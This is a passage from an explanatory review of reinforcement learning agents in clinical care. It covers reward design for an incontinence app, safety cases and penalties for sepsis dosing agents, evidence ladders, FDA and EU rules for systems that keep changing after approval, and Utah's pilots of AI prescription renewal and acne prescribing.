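An agent can adjust the probabilities as it learns. It might send a suggestion 80% of the time when someone is free and 20% of the time when they are busy. Simply comparing how much people walk with and without a suggestion would then be misleading, because people who are free walk more anyway. Researchers can correct for this with the same kind of weights used to evaluate policies from hospital records. They know the probabilities because the software sets them, whereas with hospital records they can only estimate them. This is why Zhao wants studies to report the probabilities.

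The design works best for effects that appear quickly. Zhao warns that people may get used to repeated messages or find them a burden, and that someone who doesn't respond may have given up on the programme. Taking more steps in the next half hour doesn't show that anyone will be healthier in a year. The sample size for detecting rare harms is still 40 participants.

### Rewarding adherence instead of symptoms

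Many men leak urine after surgery to remove the prostate. Exercises for the pelvic floor muscles can help, but people often stop doing them. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, built an app in which an agent adjusts each man's exercises, drinking times and toilet schedule. They developed it with data from 150 patients and then tested it on 16 others for three months, without a comparison group.

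The agent's reward increased when a patient kept to the plan and completed its tasks. It decreased when the plan changed abruptly or came close to a safety limit, for example by prompting the patient to use the toilet too often. Fan and colleagues chose not to use leaks or symptom scores as direct rewards. Symptoms improve slowly and differently in each man, so a change in leakage this week is weak evidence of whether yesterday's adjustment was right, while the agent can learn the same day whether he did his exercises. The researchers also considered it safer and more stable for a first study not to reward symptom changes directly.

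Rewarding completion is reasonable if the exercises work and the main problem is that people skip them. But it can favour a plan that is too easy. Suppose a patient would complete a 20-minute session on 90% of days but a 40-minute session on only 60%. The longer session would give him an average of 24 minutes of exercise a day instead of 18, but the reward would favour the shorter one. The agent also earns a high reward when a patient does everything the app asks and still leaks.

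In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a review of 46 studies, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) warn that short-term rewards can conflict with long-term ones. Fan and colleagues say that clinical outcomes were not direct rewards, but they may not have separated the two completely, because in one of their examples the penalty shrinks when a patient leaks less.

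The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. However, 11 of the 16 men had had surgery within the previous three months, and many men improve in the months after surgery without an app. Taking part in a study may also have made them more diligent. The paper doesn't report adverse events.

A control group helps with the second problem. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports a 2024 trial in which an agent personalised text messages to people with diabetes, and electronic pill bottles recorded when they took their medicine. The bottles may themselves remind people to take their pills, so the control group received them too. The trial was small, and the paper recommends testing whether such messages improve long-term health.

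### Riskier agents did less learning on people

The four agents described in most detail differed in how much they could learn during the study and how freely they could act.

| Agent | What it chose | Learning during the study | Limits set in advance | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol (Moore and colleagues) | Infusion rate every five seconds | None | 15 pump rates | Anaesthetist present, no approval of each dose |
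| Insulin (Wang and colleagues) | Insulin doses | None described | 1 to 40 units | Doctor confirmed or rejected doses |
| Incontinence (Fan and colleagues) | Exercises, drinking and toilet times | Unclear | Ranges for each change | Clinician reviewed doubtful advice |
| Back pain (Piette and colleagues, planned) | Type of weekly session | Continuous, across patients | Three session types | Automatic changes between sessions |

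Agents mostly learned from patients during treatment when the risk was low. Both drug agents finished learning before they were used on patients, while the pain agent was designed to learn from everyone it treated. HeartSteps fits the pattern because an unhelpful suggestion to take a walk usually does little harm and researchers can safely randomise it thousands of times.

The incontinence agent fits less well. Its actions were fairly safe, but Fan and colleagues say that it learned only from past data and did not explore on patients. But they also say that it occasionally tried an action other than the one it rated highest, so it may have explored within its safety ranges. In three of the 16 cases, the system's confidence in its advice was so low that it passed the decision to a clinician.

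The propofol agent gave the most immediately dangerous treatment, but it was the only drug agent that acted without prior approval. It set a new rate every five seconds, too often for an anaesthetist to approve each one, whereas a doctor can easily check insulin doses twice a day. Propofol also wears off quickly, and an anaesthetist was there to step in. An insulin injection can keep lowering glucose for hours, so it makes more sense to check the dose beforehand.

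These choices seem sensible, but the studies can't show how much safety they added, because none compared a fixed policy with one that kept learning, or doctor-approved doses with doses the agent gave alone.

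## What must be shown before a learning system may treat patients?

None of the drug studies was large enough to show that an RL agent is safe. A hospital or regulator therefore has to combine evidence from past records, simulations, doctors' reviews and small trials, and decide whether together it shows that the agent is safe. Engineers who build railways and nuclear plants face a similar problem, and in Britain they have to write a document called a safety case.

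### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with one broad claim and splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each of them directly. The National Health Service in England requires a safety case for health software.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) builds part of a safety case for an RL agent that advises doctors on doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. This agent is different from the AI Clinician, although both cover the same two drugs. The main claim in the safety case is that the risk from giving these drugs is under control. The paper divides that claim by drug, then by hazard, then by the barriers that should keep each hazard from harming a patient.

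A team of safety engineers, machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant analysed one hazard in detail, a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which can make blood pressure collapse or surge. They traced the treatment process backwards and found 19 possible causes. Some had nothing to do with the agent, such as a kinked line or a nurse's miscalculation. Another was that the agent recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it because of automation bias.

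Jia and colleagues then checked how often the agent would cause the hazard. Among 2,160 test patients, 3% had received consecutive doses that differed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while 35% would have under the agent's policy. They gave the agent information about how much the dose had changed and penalized large jumps during training, which cut the agent's rate to 8%.

Jia and colleagues had required the agent's rate to be "close to clinician practice" and concluded that it was. But 8% is nearly three times 3%, and they had not defined "close" numerically. Setting a threshold before the test would have made this step of the argument much stronger. They also left the claims about fluid and the other vasopressor hazards for later, so the main claim still lacks most of its support.

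### Four dangerous decisions by the AI Clinician and by doctors

The AI Clinician learned its doses from hospital records, and nothing in its programming ruled out obviously dangerous ones. Jia identified this as a hazard, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, then defined four dangerous decisions with the help of expert clinicians and counted them in the records:

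| Decision | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

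Overall, doctors made one of these decisions at 2.2% of 984,269 points in the records, and the AI Clinician would have done so at 2.0%. It did better than the doctors on three of the four hazards. The difference on the third hazard in the table could be due to chance.

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each dangerous decision and retrained the agent. They chose the number by trial and error. The rate fell to 1.9%, which is 12% lower than the doctors' rate but still amounts to 18,929 dangerous recommendations.

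Like any penalty, this one still lets the agent choose dangerous doses. On the original reward scale of −100 to +100, a 30-point penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival, so the agent will still recommend a dangerous dose if it estimates that the dose would improve the chance of survival by more than that amount. A shield could block both kinds of overdose whenever the monitors show the relevant readings, and it could call a doctor for the two kinds of undertreatment.

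Calling a doctor might also be better than blocking some of the overdoses, because a few of the "dangerous" decisions were probably right. Festor and colleagues note that some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. Doctors may have deliberately withheld treatment for low pressure from some patients who were dying. They also left low pressure untreated more often in patients who were less ill, perhaps because they judged it tolerable. The 2.2% therefore probably overstates the doctors' mistakes, which makes the agent's advantage less impressive. The researchers did not measure whether patients did worse after these decisions.

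They also estimated that the new penalties reduced performance only slightly. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. On the original reward scale, ignoring the discount, these scores would mean that almost everyone survives under the original policy and half of the doctors' patients die. In the earlier work on the AI Clinician, actual mortality was about 22.5%. The estimates are therefore poor evidence that the penalties had little effect on performance.

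Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient. It doesn't cover other known hazards, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure, or how doctors respond to the advice. The team studied those responses in the simulated intensive care unit, where doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations.

### Six rungs of evidence

Zhao's "evidence ladder" is a way to judge how far the evidence for a medical RL system has progressed. It has six rungs, and each depends on the ones below it. The last column of this table adds some points that are not in Zhao.

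| Rung | Question | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and rewards fit the medical decision? | Whether any policy improves care |
| Identification | Can past records support a fair comparison of treatments? | That doctors' choices didn't depend on something unrecorded |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to do better than current care? | What happens when doctors and patients use it |
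| Stress testing | Does the result survive changes in patients, practice or assumptions? | How the policy copes with changes nobody thought to test |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | Rare harms, or results in very different hospitals |
| Monitoring after launch | Does the benefit last? | That the next patient is safe, since it detects harm only afterwards |

The AI Clinician has some evidence on the first four rungs. The simulation with doctors was a step towards the fifth, but it involved no real patients. The insulin agent that treated 16 hospital patients reached the fifth rung, but without a comparison group. The highest rung a system has reached is therefore a poor measure of how strong its evidence is.

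Stress tests on past records also can't cover conditions that arise only once the new policy is in use. Zhao recommends moving gradually from simulation and outside records to silent deployment, in which the agent makes recommendations that don't affect care, and then to limited advice and controlled studies. Researchers would also publish an "evidence card" stating the highest stage reached, who approved the system, and what would trigger a new evaluation or a return to the old version.

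### Rules for systems that change after approval

Test results apply to the version that developers tested, which is a problem for regulators if the system keeps learning. In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again each time.

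In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan for the sepsis agent might allow retraining every three months on new records but keep the same inputs and dose limits. Each new version would have to pass a fixed safety test on data kept out of training, and the hospital would keep the old version if the new one failed. The plan can include automatic updates, but the company has to specify them in advance. Specifying updates in advance would be difficult for an agent that may change in any direction after each patient.

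The European Union's AI Act treats changes similarly. Changes that a company describes in advance and that form part of the original assessment don't require a new one. For high-risk systems that keep learning, the Act also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which could happen if an agent learned from doctors' approvals of its own subtle errors.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, so doctors could have all these abilities and still miss many unsafe doses.

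These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Prescription refills in Utah

Utah is already letting AI renew some prescriptions, with less review by doctors at each stage. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the office can suspend certain rules for a limited test only jointly with the agency that regulates the industry. In January 2026 the office launched a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The AI can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

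A patient photographs the old label, and the system checks a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties have signed despite its title, sets out three stages:

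1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a stricter version, with 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement's list has at least nine groups, so the first stage could then cover 2,250 requests or more.

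The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often its AI and the doctors agree, but sets no score that would permit the next stage. A high rate of agreement with doctors can also be misleading. If 1% of requests should be refused and the AI approves them all, it will agree with a perfect doctor 99% of the time. By the 3/n rule, zero serious errors in 250 patients would still be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%. In the third stage, the monthly review would miss at least 90% of any dangerous renewals.

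### Who evaluates the refills, and why doctors object

Doctronic's own physicians review the cases, and the company reports to the state every month. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

About three months after the launch, the Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated every reported disagreement between its AI and the doctors as a "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside security test found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, but the office judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

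From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data cited by Nonalgorithmic. Doctronic claims that the AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. Even if Doctronic had followed up 600 patients and found no adverse events, the risk could still be as high as about 0.5%. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a different doctor.

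In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh medical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The listed medicines include blood thinners, whose safe dose can depend on kidney function, and patients may not know that their kidney function has changed.

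The state refused, and in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They said that the AI must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the second stage and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it does not meet safety benchmarks, and they invited the board to examine the results. This is a reasonable defence of the first stage, but the doctors were mainly worried about what happens once a doctor no longer approves every renewal.

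### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. A refill continues a treatment that a clinician chose for that patient, but here the AI must also decide whether the treatment is suitable. A mistake with an acne cream is usually less dangerous than one with a blood thinner, though. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that this pilot also has three stages of physician review.

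The Utah office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides for state-vetted outside auditors to help check the results, so the state relies less on Nolla Health's own evaluation. The agreement also forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm its AI causes.

### Whether the refill system learns from its reviews

Doctronic's agreement doesn't mention reinforcement learning. It includes plans for "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI, but doesn't specify whether doctors' approvals and rejections will also become training data.

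It also has no rule for testing an updated version. If Doctronic retrained its AI after the first 250 patients, the reviews of those cases would describe the old version, but the new one could go straight to the second stage. An FDA change control plan could supply such a rule, but Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).
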